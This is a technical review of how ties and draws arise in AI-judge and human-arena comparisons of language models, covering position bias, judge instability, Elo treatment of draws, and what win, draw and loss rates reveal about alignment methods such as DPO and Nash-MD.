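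Evaluators still swap the order in 2026, but they combine the two verdicts differently. *LaoBench* lets the judge answer A, B or tie and averages the results, so a win in one order and a tie in the other is worth 0.75. A stricter rule that requires a win in both orders would record that result as a draw. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the judge's probabilities for each verdict as well as the verdict itself, partly to resolve ambiguous ties.

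*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the swap rule against human preferences on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The rule raised agreement by 4.7 points for Gemini Flash and by 0.7 to 3.0 points for three other judges, though these smaller gains could have been chance. On adversarial pairs from LLMBar, which tests whether judges recognise which answer followed the instructions, the rule lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

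### Equal scores and declared ties

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared two judging formats on the same 7,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 as the judge. When the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal for 59.8% of pairs. When it was given both answers together and could reply A, B or TIE, it replied TIE for 3.9%.

The reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs that tied on score, or about 87%, so most ties were between answers of different quality. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was 78.5% accurate. The judge had used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so many different answers received the same score. In a separate test on 500 prompts with four answers each, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%.

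The 3.9% also reflects the prompt's instruction that ties were "not allowed unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". Fewer ties don't guarantee better choices. When GPT-5 picked the best of four answers on 40 prompts, scoring each answer separately captured 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparing every pair directly captured 68.6%.

AI judges that are free to declare a tie can do so very often. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used 13,952 comparisons between arguments, in which people had called a tie 14% to 18% of the time, depending on the aspect of quality. In some settings, AI judges called a tie 63% to 74% of the time. Larger models did so less often.

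*GenArena* (2026) tested the effect of allowing ties, using a model that judges generated images. On pairs where people had seen a clear winner, the judge chose a tie nearly 40% of the time and was right 54.9% of the time. Without the tie option, it was right 83.9% of the time. If its other verdicts stayed the same, removing the option turned roughly 29 of every 40 ties into correct verdicts and 11 into wrong ones, so the judge could usually pick the right image in pairs it had called ties.

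### Contradictions despite a clear difference

Forcing a choice doesn't eliminate draws if the evaluator also swaps the order of the options. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models decide which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages, so every pair had a known winner. The models had to pick one passage each time, but a pair counted as a tie if a model's verdicts in the two orders contradicted each other.

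Tie rates ranged from 23.8% to 45.4%. The lowest figure may be a misprint, because that model's correct, tied and wrong shares add up to only 94%. If the missing 6 points were ties, its tie rate would be 29.8%. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of pairs were tied.

When the models gave consistent verdicts, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. For Qwen-3-8B on the 2019 queries, the better passage won 50.6% of the time, drew 45.4% and lost 4.0%. None of the pairs were evenly matched, although someone who saw only these rates might conclude that nearly half were.

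The judge's confidence doesn't reveal the problem. In about three-quarters of the ties, the judge gave its chosen answer a probability above 0.95 in both orders, even though the two choices contradicted each other. Yu and colleagues interpret such a tie as the judge treating the passages as equally relevant, but a strong preference for one position would produce the same pattern.

### Verdicts that change on repetition

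A judge may also contradict itself by chance, because identical requests can get different replies. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so it may have caused some of these differences. At temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

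*Pinned and Still Unstable* ran each of four judges ten times on the same comparisons, with the order of the answers fixed and the temperature at 0. A win in one run and a tie in another counted as a disagreement. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the chance that two runs disagreed about a comparison was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's disagreements came from 12.5% of comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

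For these judges, random changes alone would therefore produce contradictory verdicts after an order swap in roughly 5% of comparisons or fewer. Hosseini and colleagues also ran their judge at temperature 0, and it gave contradictory verdicts on 42.3% of the base policy's comparisons. Their judge was a different model, so the two rates are only loosely comparable, but position bias probably caused most of those draws.

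### How often a contradiction means a near match

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured how contradictions depend on the difference in quality between two texts. They used 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Six judges compared pairs from each set in both orders.

The table gives the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts. For the readability texts, "close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest differences in the teachers' ranking, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest. For the essays, "close" pairs have the same human score, and "far" pairs have scores at least two points apart.

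| Judge | Readability, close | Readability, far | Essays, close | Essays, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

Every judge contradicted itself more often on close pairs, which supports reading a draw as a near match. For GPT-5.4-mini on the readability texts, the closest quarter of pairs produced about 43% of all contradictions and the farthest quarter produced 5%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) similarly reports that people voting on chatbots declared more ties when the models were closely matched.

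But a draw from Gemma-3-4B is only weak evidence of how close two texts are. This judge contradicted itself on about half of the far pairs. On the readability texts, the closest quarter of pairs produced 29% of its contradictions and the farthest quarter 17%. Each would have produced 25% if closeness had no effect.

Judges also often pick a winner when two answers are close in quality. When two essays had the same human score, the other five judges picked the same essay in both orders 62% to 78% of the time. Some of these essays probably did differ in quality, since a six-point scale is coarse. Still, a low draw rate is no evidence that most answers differ much.

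Some far pairs still end as draws. Brocai and Becker suggest that this happens because the judge rates some texts as close even though people consider them very different.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show how position bias and near matches can combine to produce ties. They had Qwen3.6-27B judge pairs with a known correct answer four times each, using two prompts with both answer orders. At temperature 0, 929 sets of four votes tied two–two. In 905 of these, all four calls chose the answer that came first.

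The bias produced these ties mostly on pairs where the judge had no strong preference. In the main experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the tie rate from 19.1% to 38.8%. The rate rose by 36.8 points where the judge's average preference at temperature 1 was nearly even, but by only 0.7 points where it clearly preferred the correct answer. This fits the idea of a draw threshold, though the judge may have had no strong preference because it failed to recognise the correct answer.

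### The same answers with a different judge

If the judge affects the number of draws, changing the judge can change how a policy appears to have improved. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models judge the same answers to 100 personal dilemmas, always against the same opponent. The judges could not declare a tie, but contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The draw rate ranged from 25% with Claude 3 Opus to 77% with Qwen1.5-32B. Because the answers were identical, the whole difference came from the judges, though both are old models.

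A simple case from Feng and colleagues shows what position bias does to the three rates. Suppose the judge picks the policy's answer with probability π + d when it comes first and π − d when it comes second. With one independent call in each order, the rates are:

Wins = (π + d)(π − d) = π² − d²

Losses = (1 − π)² − d²

Draws = 2π(1 − π) + 2d²

With π = 0.6 and no position bias, this gives 36% wins, 48% draws and 16% losses. With d = 0.4, it gives 20% wins, 80% draws and no losses. The bias removes the same amount from wins and losses, so the expected win rate is 60% in both cases. An evaluator who looked only at outright wins would think the first result was much better.

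The threshold model allows the same calculation for HelpSteer2. If position bias caused the draws there, a judge with half the bias would have half the draw threshold. In the table, each policy keeps its estimated average gap and spread, and only the judge changes.

| Judge's position bias | Base policy | Nash-MD | Change in wins | Change in losses | Gain in EWR | Share of gain from fewer losses |
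|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 13.0/42.3/44.7 | 14.0/55.0/31.0 | +1.0 | −13.7 | +7.4 | 93% |
| Half | 20.9/21.9/57.2 | 24.6/29.4/46.0 | +3.8 | −11.3 | +7.5 | 75% |
| None | 31.0/0/69.0 | 38.5/0/61.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 | +7.5 | 50% |

With an unbiased judge, the fine-tuned model's gain would look like losses turning into wins, although its answers would be the same. The expected win rate would hardly change.

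That stability depends on the model's assumption about how good the answers in the drawn comparisons were. If a better judge turned half of the base policy's draws into wins but only 35% of Nash-MD's, the win rates would be 34.2% and 33.3%, and the gain would disappear. If it turned 30% of the base policy's draws and half of Nash-MD's into wins, the gain would be 15.8 points. The published rates can't show which case is closer to the truth.

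A change of prompt can have an even larger effect. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested instructions that tell a judge to ignore citations and other signs of sourcing, which can bias its verdict. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt chose the answer that displayed sources 85.8% of the time, even though the two answers otherwise had the same content and the correct verdict was a tie. Near-identical answers therefore don't reliably produce draws.

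The side effect appeared on 100 other pairs. In each pair, both answers were correct, but one left out a step in its supporting evidence. Two human annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of the pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called a tie in the other 28.5%. With the strictest prompt, which the researchers included as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time, down from 100% with the plain prompt, and nearly all its other verdicts were ties. The judges still recognised plainly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy.

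Suppose alignment changes a model's answers from wrong to correct but incomplete, and the opponent's answers are correct and complete. Given the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 would record losses both before and after alignment, but given the strictest prompt, it would record draws after alignment. Whether the improvement shows up as losses turning into draws therefore depends on the prompt.

A different method recovered most of the lost distinctions. One call rewrote each answer without its citations but kept a record of missing evidence and other weaknesses, and a second call compared the rewritten versions. Five judges then chose the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. The method costs more than five times as much as a single call, and Zhao and colleagues note that its first step may already do part of the judging.

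### Checks that tell the cases apart

An evaluator can start by counting how often the judge chose the first position in the contradictory verdicts already collected. If chance caused the contradictions, the judge should have chosen each position about equally often. A strong imbalance points to position bias. The count has to come from the same task, because the bias can reverse from one task to another. In the experiment by Brocai and Becker, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first text in 97% of its contradictions on readability but in only 3% on essays.

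This count doesn't show whether the answers were close in quality. To find out, the evaluator can add control pairs with a known difference, such as a good answer and a copy with one important step removed. If the judge often calls these pairs draws, its draws on the real prompts are weak evidence that the answers were close. Pairs that differ only in presentation test for the opposite error, where the judge picks a winner when it should call a draw.

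The most direct check is to give the drawn comparisons to a second judge that does well on the control pairs. If it also mostly declares ties or contradicts itself, the answers are probably close. If it consistently prefers one side, the first judge missed a difference. If its verdicts split evenly, it may be guessing, or each side may be clearly better on half the prompts. Repeating the comparisons in both orders separates these cases, because guesses will change much more often than real preferences.

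Nash-MD had 55 draws, so the second judge's split would have a standard error of about 7 points. That is small enough to distinguish an even split from 70/30 but not from 55/45. The base policy's draws need the same check, since the gain depends on both sets of draws.

Two AI judges may share a bias, so some human labels are also useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's errors from a small human-labelled sample and corrects the win rate for them. With 10% of the data labelled, the correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots tested. To correct all three rates, an evaluator would need to know how often the judge gives a win, a draw or a loss for each human verdict, including ties.

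## Draws in human votes

Human judges call draws too, as AI judges do. The largest collections of human judgments come from arenas, public websites where visitors compare two anonymous models. A voter may call a draw because both answers are good or because neither is, and half credit treats these two cases alike.

### How an arena vote works

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models that the site chooses. The visitor then picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

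Since May 2025, the visitor has also been able to ask a follow-up question after voting, and two newly selected models answer it. According to LMArena (2025), which runs the site, both new models continue from the winning answer. After either kind of draw, each continues from the previous answer on its own side. A bad answer can therefore count against a model that didn't write it. About 30% of votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from follow-ups.

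The table gives the share of each kind of vote in two arenas. The first row comes from 1.8 million votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The second comes from *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected 1,291 valid votes in four days, online and at a conference on language models.

| Arena | One answer better | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 64.3% | 18.7% | 17.0% |
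| RSI Arena, 2026 | 77.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% |

The lower draw rate in 2026 may reflect better models, but the voters were also different, and the organisers had removed votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers.

### Both good and both bad

Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a voter chooses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below that voter's threshold for an acceptable one. A voter can therefore choose it even when one answer is much better than the other, whereas an ordinary tie depends on the gap between the two answers.

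Chatbot Arena voters could choose a tie without saying that the answers were good, although those who disliked both had a separate button. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a clearer set of options: left preferred, right preferred, both good and both bad.

If 14 losses in 100 become draws, the expected win rate rises by 7 points, whether the draws are "both good" or "both bad". With "both good" draws, the policy gives an acceptable answer on 14 more prompts. If the draws are "both bad", the policy gives an acceptable answer on none of those prompts, and the user no longer gets one from the opponent either.

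Under the threshold rule, better answers from the policy can't produce this second change. The voter originally preferred the opponent's answer, so that answer was above the threshold. The vote can become "both bad" only if the opponent gives a worse answer or the voter becomes stricter. Real voters may not follow the rule exactly. For instance, a better answer from the policy could reveal an error in the opponent's answer that the voter had missed, but the user would still have no answer worth keeping.

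Most scoring rules treat a tie and a "both bad" vote the same. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play pairs of games built by AI coding agents, counts either vote as half a win for each side. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which covers LMArena's 2025 votes, scores "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss, so turning losses into "both bad" draws does not raise a model's score.

"Both bad" votes are less common for stronger models. In the data Chen and colleagues analysed, they made up 20.4% of votes for the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% for the strongest third. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare research ideas written by models, the six top-ranked models were involved in such votes 0.4% of the time on average, while the six lowest-ranked were involved 4.5% of the time. An alignment method that improves answers should therefore usually reduce "both bad" votes.

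### Voters who become stricter

Chen and colleagues also found that "both bad" votes became more common for models that hadn't changed. Within pairs of fixed model versions, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because it remained after the researchers controlled for the prompt's language, content and difficulty. The same voters became stricter over time, and new voters started out stricter than earlier newcomers had. People had probably got used to better AI, though we can't tell from the votes whether they raised their standards or noticed more flaws.

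The extra "both bad" votes replaced decided votes (those with a winner), while ordinary ties stayed level. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decided votes also stayed level. This shift in voting can look like losses turning into draws. Suppose a policy starts with win/draw/loss rates of 20/35/45. At the 2024 rate, about 10 points of decided votes would become "both bad" in five months. If the policy kept its share of the decided votes, its rates would become 16.9/45.0/38.1. Losses would fall by 6.9 points and the expected win rate would rise from 37.5% to 39.4%, even though no model had changed.

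An evaluator can avoid this by collecting votes on the base and aligned policies in the same weeks. If the base policy's votes are older, the evaluator can correct for the drift using votes on other unchanged models. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

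### Whether a draw means equal ability

Arena ratings usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. In the Elo system, borrowed from chess, a model's expected score against an opponent is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)),

and after each vote its rating changes by K × (result − E), where K sets the size of the updates and a draw counts as 1/2. A model rated 1100 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 1000. If they draw and K is 10, the stronger model loses 1.4 points and the weaker one gains 1.4.

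Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question this. They suggest that many draws happen because the prompt is easy enough for both models to answer well, or because it has one correct answer that both models give. Such a draw is weak evidence of which model is better, so it shouldn't bring their ratings closer together.

They tested the idea on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web, and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of each set were draws. They used four rating systems:

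- Elo.
- Glicko-2, a later chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.
- The version of Bradley–Terry that Chatbot Arena used, updated after every vote.
- TrueSkill, which Microsoft designed to match players on Xbox Live and which treats each rating as a probability distribution.

The system went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each as a win, draw or loss from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. It predicted a draw if the two models' expected scores were close enough. Tang and colleagues then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, though the system still had to predict draws.

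In relative terms, leaving out these updates improved accuracy by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill, averaged over the datasets. On the image dataset, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Very easy prompts (difficulty 0) were 37% more likely than other prompts to end in a draw (risk ratio 1.37). If other prompts ended in a draw 35% of the time, very easy ones would do so about 48% of the time. Highly objective prompts (subjectivity 0) had a similar risk ratio of 1.35. Most other difficulty and subjectivity ratings made no clear difference, although the most subjective prompts produced fewer draws. The gap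 between the two models' ratings barely mattered. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

The rating test shows that these four systems interpret draws incorrectly, but draws may still contain information. A system that took the prompt's difficulty into account might get useful information from a draw on a hard question. The results also fit the idea of a draw threshold, since the quality gap between two answers to an easy question can be small even when the models differ greatly in ability.

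### Why closely matched models can still tie more

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* seems to contradict Tang and colleagues. It uses the margin δ to measure how closely two models are matched. The margin is the distance between 50% and one model's share of the decided votes, so a 60/40 split gives 0.10. Among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decided votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575.

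The main analysis has only 34 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.76 to −0.29. Closely matched models probably do tie more often, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

The two studies probably count different things as draws. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's 2023 data label "tie" and "tie (bothbad)" separately. The median of 11.4% would make sense if that study counted only "tie". The 30% to 40% in the datasets of Tang and colleagues is close to the 35.7% that the two labels together make up in the longer record. "Both bad" votes depend on how good the answers are, so including them would weaken any link between draws and closely matched models.

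The studies also use different measures of how close two models are. One uses each pair's own results, averaged over hundreds of prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancel out. The other uses the gap between two overall ratings to explain single votes, where the prompt can matter more than the models. Running both analyses on the same votes, with the two kinds of draw counted separately, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

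Draws therefore depend on the models and the prompts, and also on what voters are asked to judge. Experts in *Ideation Arena* compared pairs of research ideas on several qualities. They called ties most often on significance, in 19.2% of comparisons, and least often on overall quality.

### How easy prompts limit wins

If the opponent's answer to an easy question is already correct and complete, the policy can hardly do better than a draw. Suppose the base policy loses on 45 of 100 prompts, and 25 of those are such questions. Even a very good alignment method can then turn at most 20 losses into wins. The best it can do on the 25 easy questions is turn losses into draws.

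To check whether easy prompts limit the number of wins, an evaluator can compare a much stronger model with the same opponent. If the stronger model also draws on most of the easy prompts, the evaluator can't use them to tell whether a method produces wins. Separate win, draw and loss rates for easy and hard prompts would then be more informative than the totals.

Easy prompts don't explain why Nash-MD won so rarely on HelpSteer2, because Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent won more than twice as often there.

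### Ties between related models

A base policy and its aligned version are closely related, and related models tie more often in head-to-head comparisons. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied related models using the same record of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Different versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, and different sizes of the same generation in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Most of this difference remained when the pairs compared had equally close ratings. Pairs whose answers had more similar wording also tied more often.

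These rates appear to include "both bad" votes, since ordinary ties make up only 18.7% of the record. Some of the extra draws between related models may therefore come from prompts that both versions fail.

When related models didn't tie, the better one won more often than the ratings predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decided votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. For versions of one model, the decided votes were as one-sided as if the gap between their ratings were 1.37 times as large, which would raise a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

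Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. In the threshold model, this means a narrower spread of quality gaps. Take a policy whose answers are better than the opponent's by 0.3 draw thresholds on average:

| Spread | Win/draw/loss | Share of decided votes won |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 36/38/26 | 58% |
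| 1.5 | 32/49/19 | 62% |

When the spread is narrower, the policy draws more often and wins less often, but it wins a larger share of the decided votes. Its average lead is the same in both rows. A policy that has really improved on its base may therefore still have a low outright win rate against it, because the two are similar.

The evidence on versions comes from only 17 pairs. The multiplier of 1.37 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.20 to 1.76, and it falls to 1.19 if ties count as half a win. Newer votes from 2025 gave 1.23, with an interval that includes 1, or no effect. The versions also differ in other ways besides one round of preference training. The closest case to a base policy judged against itself comes from human choices between summaries, where two samples from the same policy gave a multiplier of 1.17. That effect didn't appear in the training part of the data alone.

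Related models' results against other opponents can give a misleading estimate of how they would do against each other. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 points. Votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were. The 260 includes only votes with a winner, so with a tie rate of 44% an evaluator would need about 460 votes in total.

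### How many votes a small lead needs

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula for the number of decided votes needed to detect a margin δ with 90% probability, using the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

Halving the margin quadruples the number of decided votes needed, n. Ties increase the total number of votes further, because they don't count towards n. The last column below assumes the 44% tie rate of related models.

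| Share of decided votes won | Decided votes needed | Total with 44% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 263 | 470 |
| 56% | 731 | 1,300 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 1,880 |
| 52% | 6,575 | 11,700 |

Small margins are common even among pairs with many votes. Six of the 34 pairs in the main analysis had a margin of 0.10 or less, and the median margin among those six would take 506 decided votes to detect.

The same formula applies to the invented head-to-head result of 20/68/12. The aligned policy won 62.5% of decided comparisons, a margin of 0.125 over an even split. Detecting that margin takes 168 decided votes. Because 68% of the comparisons are draws, the evaluator would need about 526 comparisons in total. An evaluator with 100 prompts would often miss an improvement of this size.

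The study advises evaluators to estimate the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decided votes before choosing a sample size. This gives only a rough estimate. With 50 votes, the measured share of wins has a standard error of 7 points, so a policy that truly wins 55% could easily score between 41% and 69%.

The study also recommends carefully chosen prompts when votes are scarce. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions. The study concludes that chosen prompts produce larger margins, but its figures don't clearly show this, since the median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Chatbot Arena. Leaving out prompts that nearly always end in a draw would still save votes, though the results would describe only the harder questions people ask.

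## Choosing and training alignment methods when draws are common

Many alignment methods train a model to raise its expected win rate. Both training and evaluation then give the model as much credit for turning a loss into a draw as for turning a draw into a win.

### Why win rate became the objective

Zhang and Ranganath derive their result, that preference data alone can justify only forms of win rate, from two conditions for a score:

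- If there is only one prompt, and the model and its opponent each always give the same answer, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer.
- If a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be the same mixture of their scores. Mixtures of prompts and of opponents must work the same way.

Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give one answer. The second condition therefore turns the score into an average over single comparisons, and the first settles what to average:

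score = average of h(P(y ≻ y′ | x)),

where h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. The average reward in RLHF also fits when the Bradley–Terry model holds, with h as the log-odds. But the share of existing answer pairs that a model ranks correctly does not fit, because the model may almost never give those answers.

The argument covers only what preference data can show. An evaluator who also counts factual errors has other evidence and could reasonably use other scores. Adding a label for draws wouldn't justify half credit either, because the second condition would still require an average, but the first wouldn't determine how much a draw is worth.

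### Indifference and disagreement

A preference probability of one half can describe two very different populations. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B:

| Population | Forced to choose | Allowed to call a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | about 50 choose A | 0/100/0 |
| Half strongly prefer A, half strongly prefer B | 50 choose A | 50/0/50 |

The expected win rate is 50% in both cases. Choosing a different h doesn't help, because its input is one half for both populations.

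*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026), a theoretical paper about letting users choose among several answers, uses both populations in its proofs. One proof assumes that people are indifferent and choose at random, and the other that they hold every possible ranking of the answers in equal numbers. If a policy offers three different answers against a rival's one, both populations choose one of the three 75% of the time. The extra answers give more people something they prefer in the divided population, whereas in the indifferent population the 75% only reflects the policy having supplied three of the four options.

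A policy could replace an answer that divides people with one that everybody finds equal to the opponent's. The policy's wins and losses on that prompt would all become draws, but the value of a win-rate objective would stay the same. To detect the difference, an evaluator needs several people's votes on the same pair, with a draw option, because one AI judge's verdict can't measure how much people disagree.

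### When the base policy mostly draws with itself

Draws also limit how much some methods can gain. One simple method is SFT on the preferred answer in each pair, where both answers come from the base policy. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if this training works perfectly, the new policy's win rate against the base is

50% + 2 × (variance of the answers' average preference).

An answer's average preference is its probability of beating a random answer from the base model. If all the answers are equally good, the variance of this preference is zero and the win rate stays at 50%.

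Beirami and colleagues consider a base policy that gives a better and a worse answer equally often. The two answers have average preferences of 75% and 25%, so the variance is 0.0625 and the win rate is 62.5%, compared with 75% for best-of-n sampling.

When draws get half credit, the theorem limits the gain to (1 − D)/4, where D is the share of the base's comparisons with itself that are draws. This is the variance of one comparison's score, and the average preferences of the two answers can't together account for more than that. A base that draws with itself 60% of the time can gain at most 10 points from this method, and one that draws 90% of the time can gain at most 2.5. Judging the base against itself can therefore show whether the method is worth trying. The limit doesn't apply to stricter selection, such as best-of-n.

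DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its training loss can improve while its win rate falls. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among saved versions of the model by win rate instead of training loss. If draws are common, comparing the versions' win, draw and loss rates would also show when further gains stop coming from more wins.

### Why training might mainly remove losses

The HelpSteer2 experiment used only one group of training settings, so it can't show why Nash-MD's wins barely rose. A penalty for moving away from the base policy, short training and less varied answers could each have contributed.

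Under a penalty of strength c, the best possible policy reweights the base policy's answers:

new(y) ∝ base(y) × e^(s(y)/c),

where s(y) is the answer's expected win rate. With c = 1, the best answer gains at most a factor of 2.7 over the worst, so an answer that the base gives 1% of the time stays below 3%. Rare winning answers remain rare.

This still doesn't produce a result as lopsided as Nash-MD's. Suppose the base policy had a 13.0/42.3/44.7 chance of a win, draw or loss on every prompt, and training rewarded those results directly. A penalty of about 1.7 would raise the expected win rate to Nash-MD's 41.5%, with win/draw/loss rates of 18.7/45.5/35.8. These rates are almost the same as an even improvement in every answer would give, and include nearly 5 points more wins than Nash-MD had.

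On prompts where the base never produces a winning answer, reweighting can only turn losses into draws. But Best-of-Nash won 29% of its comparisons using the same base policy's answers, so winning answers were available on many prompts. The experiment also used a penalty of only 0.01. If that is on the same scale as c, the best possible policy would be very far from the base, and the training run must have stopped well short of it.

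Zhang and Ranganath tested four penalty strengths on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with two datasets. In the six settings that optimised ordinary win rate, lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.1 always raised the win rate over the starting model, from a range of 43% to 54% to a range of 54% to 70%. Lowering it further had no consistent effect. Across all 72 combinations of settings, including other choices of h, the penalty had no clear relation to win rate (p = 0.13), but the final training loss did (p = 0.00008). They conclude that how well the optimisation succeeds matters more than the exact objective, and they suggest training with several random seeds. Since they report only win rates, the effect of the penalty on draws remains untested.

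A short training run resembles a strong penalty. If each step multiplies an answer's probability by e^(ηs), then T steps give the formula above with c = 1/(ηT), so short training alone should also add some wins. Zhou, Fazel and Du trained for ten epochs, but they scored the results with a preference model, which gives no draw rate. Measuring win, draw and loss rates at several points in one run would test this explanation.

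Less varied answers could also produce draws by making large leads and large deficits rarer. Cai and Zheng prove that exact Nash training can remove all variety. If 55% of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A, the only Nash policy always gives A. Even if users were offered several answers from this policy, all of them would be A, and 45% of people would still prefer a rival that gave B.

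A policy that gave A and B equally often would do much better if users could choose between two of its answers. Against any rival that gives one answer, at least 86% of people would find one of the two as good or better. (This measure counts a draw, where the policy and the rival offer the same answer, as a win.) Cai and Zheng propose training with more than two players, where each player's answer must beat those of all the others. They prove that k answers from the resulting policy satisfy at least k/(k + 1) of people against any single answer, or two-thirds when k is 2.

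The proof of collapse applies to an exact Nash policy with no penalty for diverging from the base model. It doesn't show that Nash-MD lost variety on HelpSteer2 or address draw rates.

Lower variety can't be the whole explanation either, and the average answer must have improved as well. In the threshold model, narrowing the base policy's spread to Nash-MD's without improving its average answer gives 7.9% wins, 48.6% draws and 43.4% losses. Wins fall sharply, losses hardly change, and the expected win rate drops to about 32%. To check for lost variety, an evaluator can judge each policy against itself. If the aligned policy draws with itself much more often than the base does, its answers have probably become more alike.

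### Training on ties

Developers often discard tied pairs before DPO training, because DPO needs a winner and a loser. Chen and colleagues tested whether ties are worth keeping by replacing DPO's Bradley–Terry formula with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas. Both versions push the model to favour a winning answer more than the base policy does, and when a pair is tied, they pull the model's preference between the two answers towards the base policy's.

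In the translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric, BLEURT, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English. The summarisation experiments used Pythia-2.8B and existing pairs of summaries, from which a DPO-trained model selected about 14,000 close pairs as ties.

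Ordinary DPO did worse when its training data included ties because it had to treat one answer in each tied pair as the winner. The two new versions of DPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on pairs with a clear winner, while staying closer to the base policy.

They also learned to recognise ties. On new translation pairs, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 33% of ties and 87% of clear preferences at the weakest penalty. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both kinds, identified more ties (72%) but fewer clear preferences (75%). The later conference version also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

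Even these versions don't distinguish indifference from disagreement. The Rao–Kupper formula implies that one tie label changes the model exactly as much as two opposite verdicts, one for each answer. In the Davidson version, a tie has half that effect. Training ordinary DPO on each tied pair in both directions would therefore be a useful comparison, because it would show how much of the benefit comes just from not labeling either tied answer the winner.

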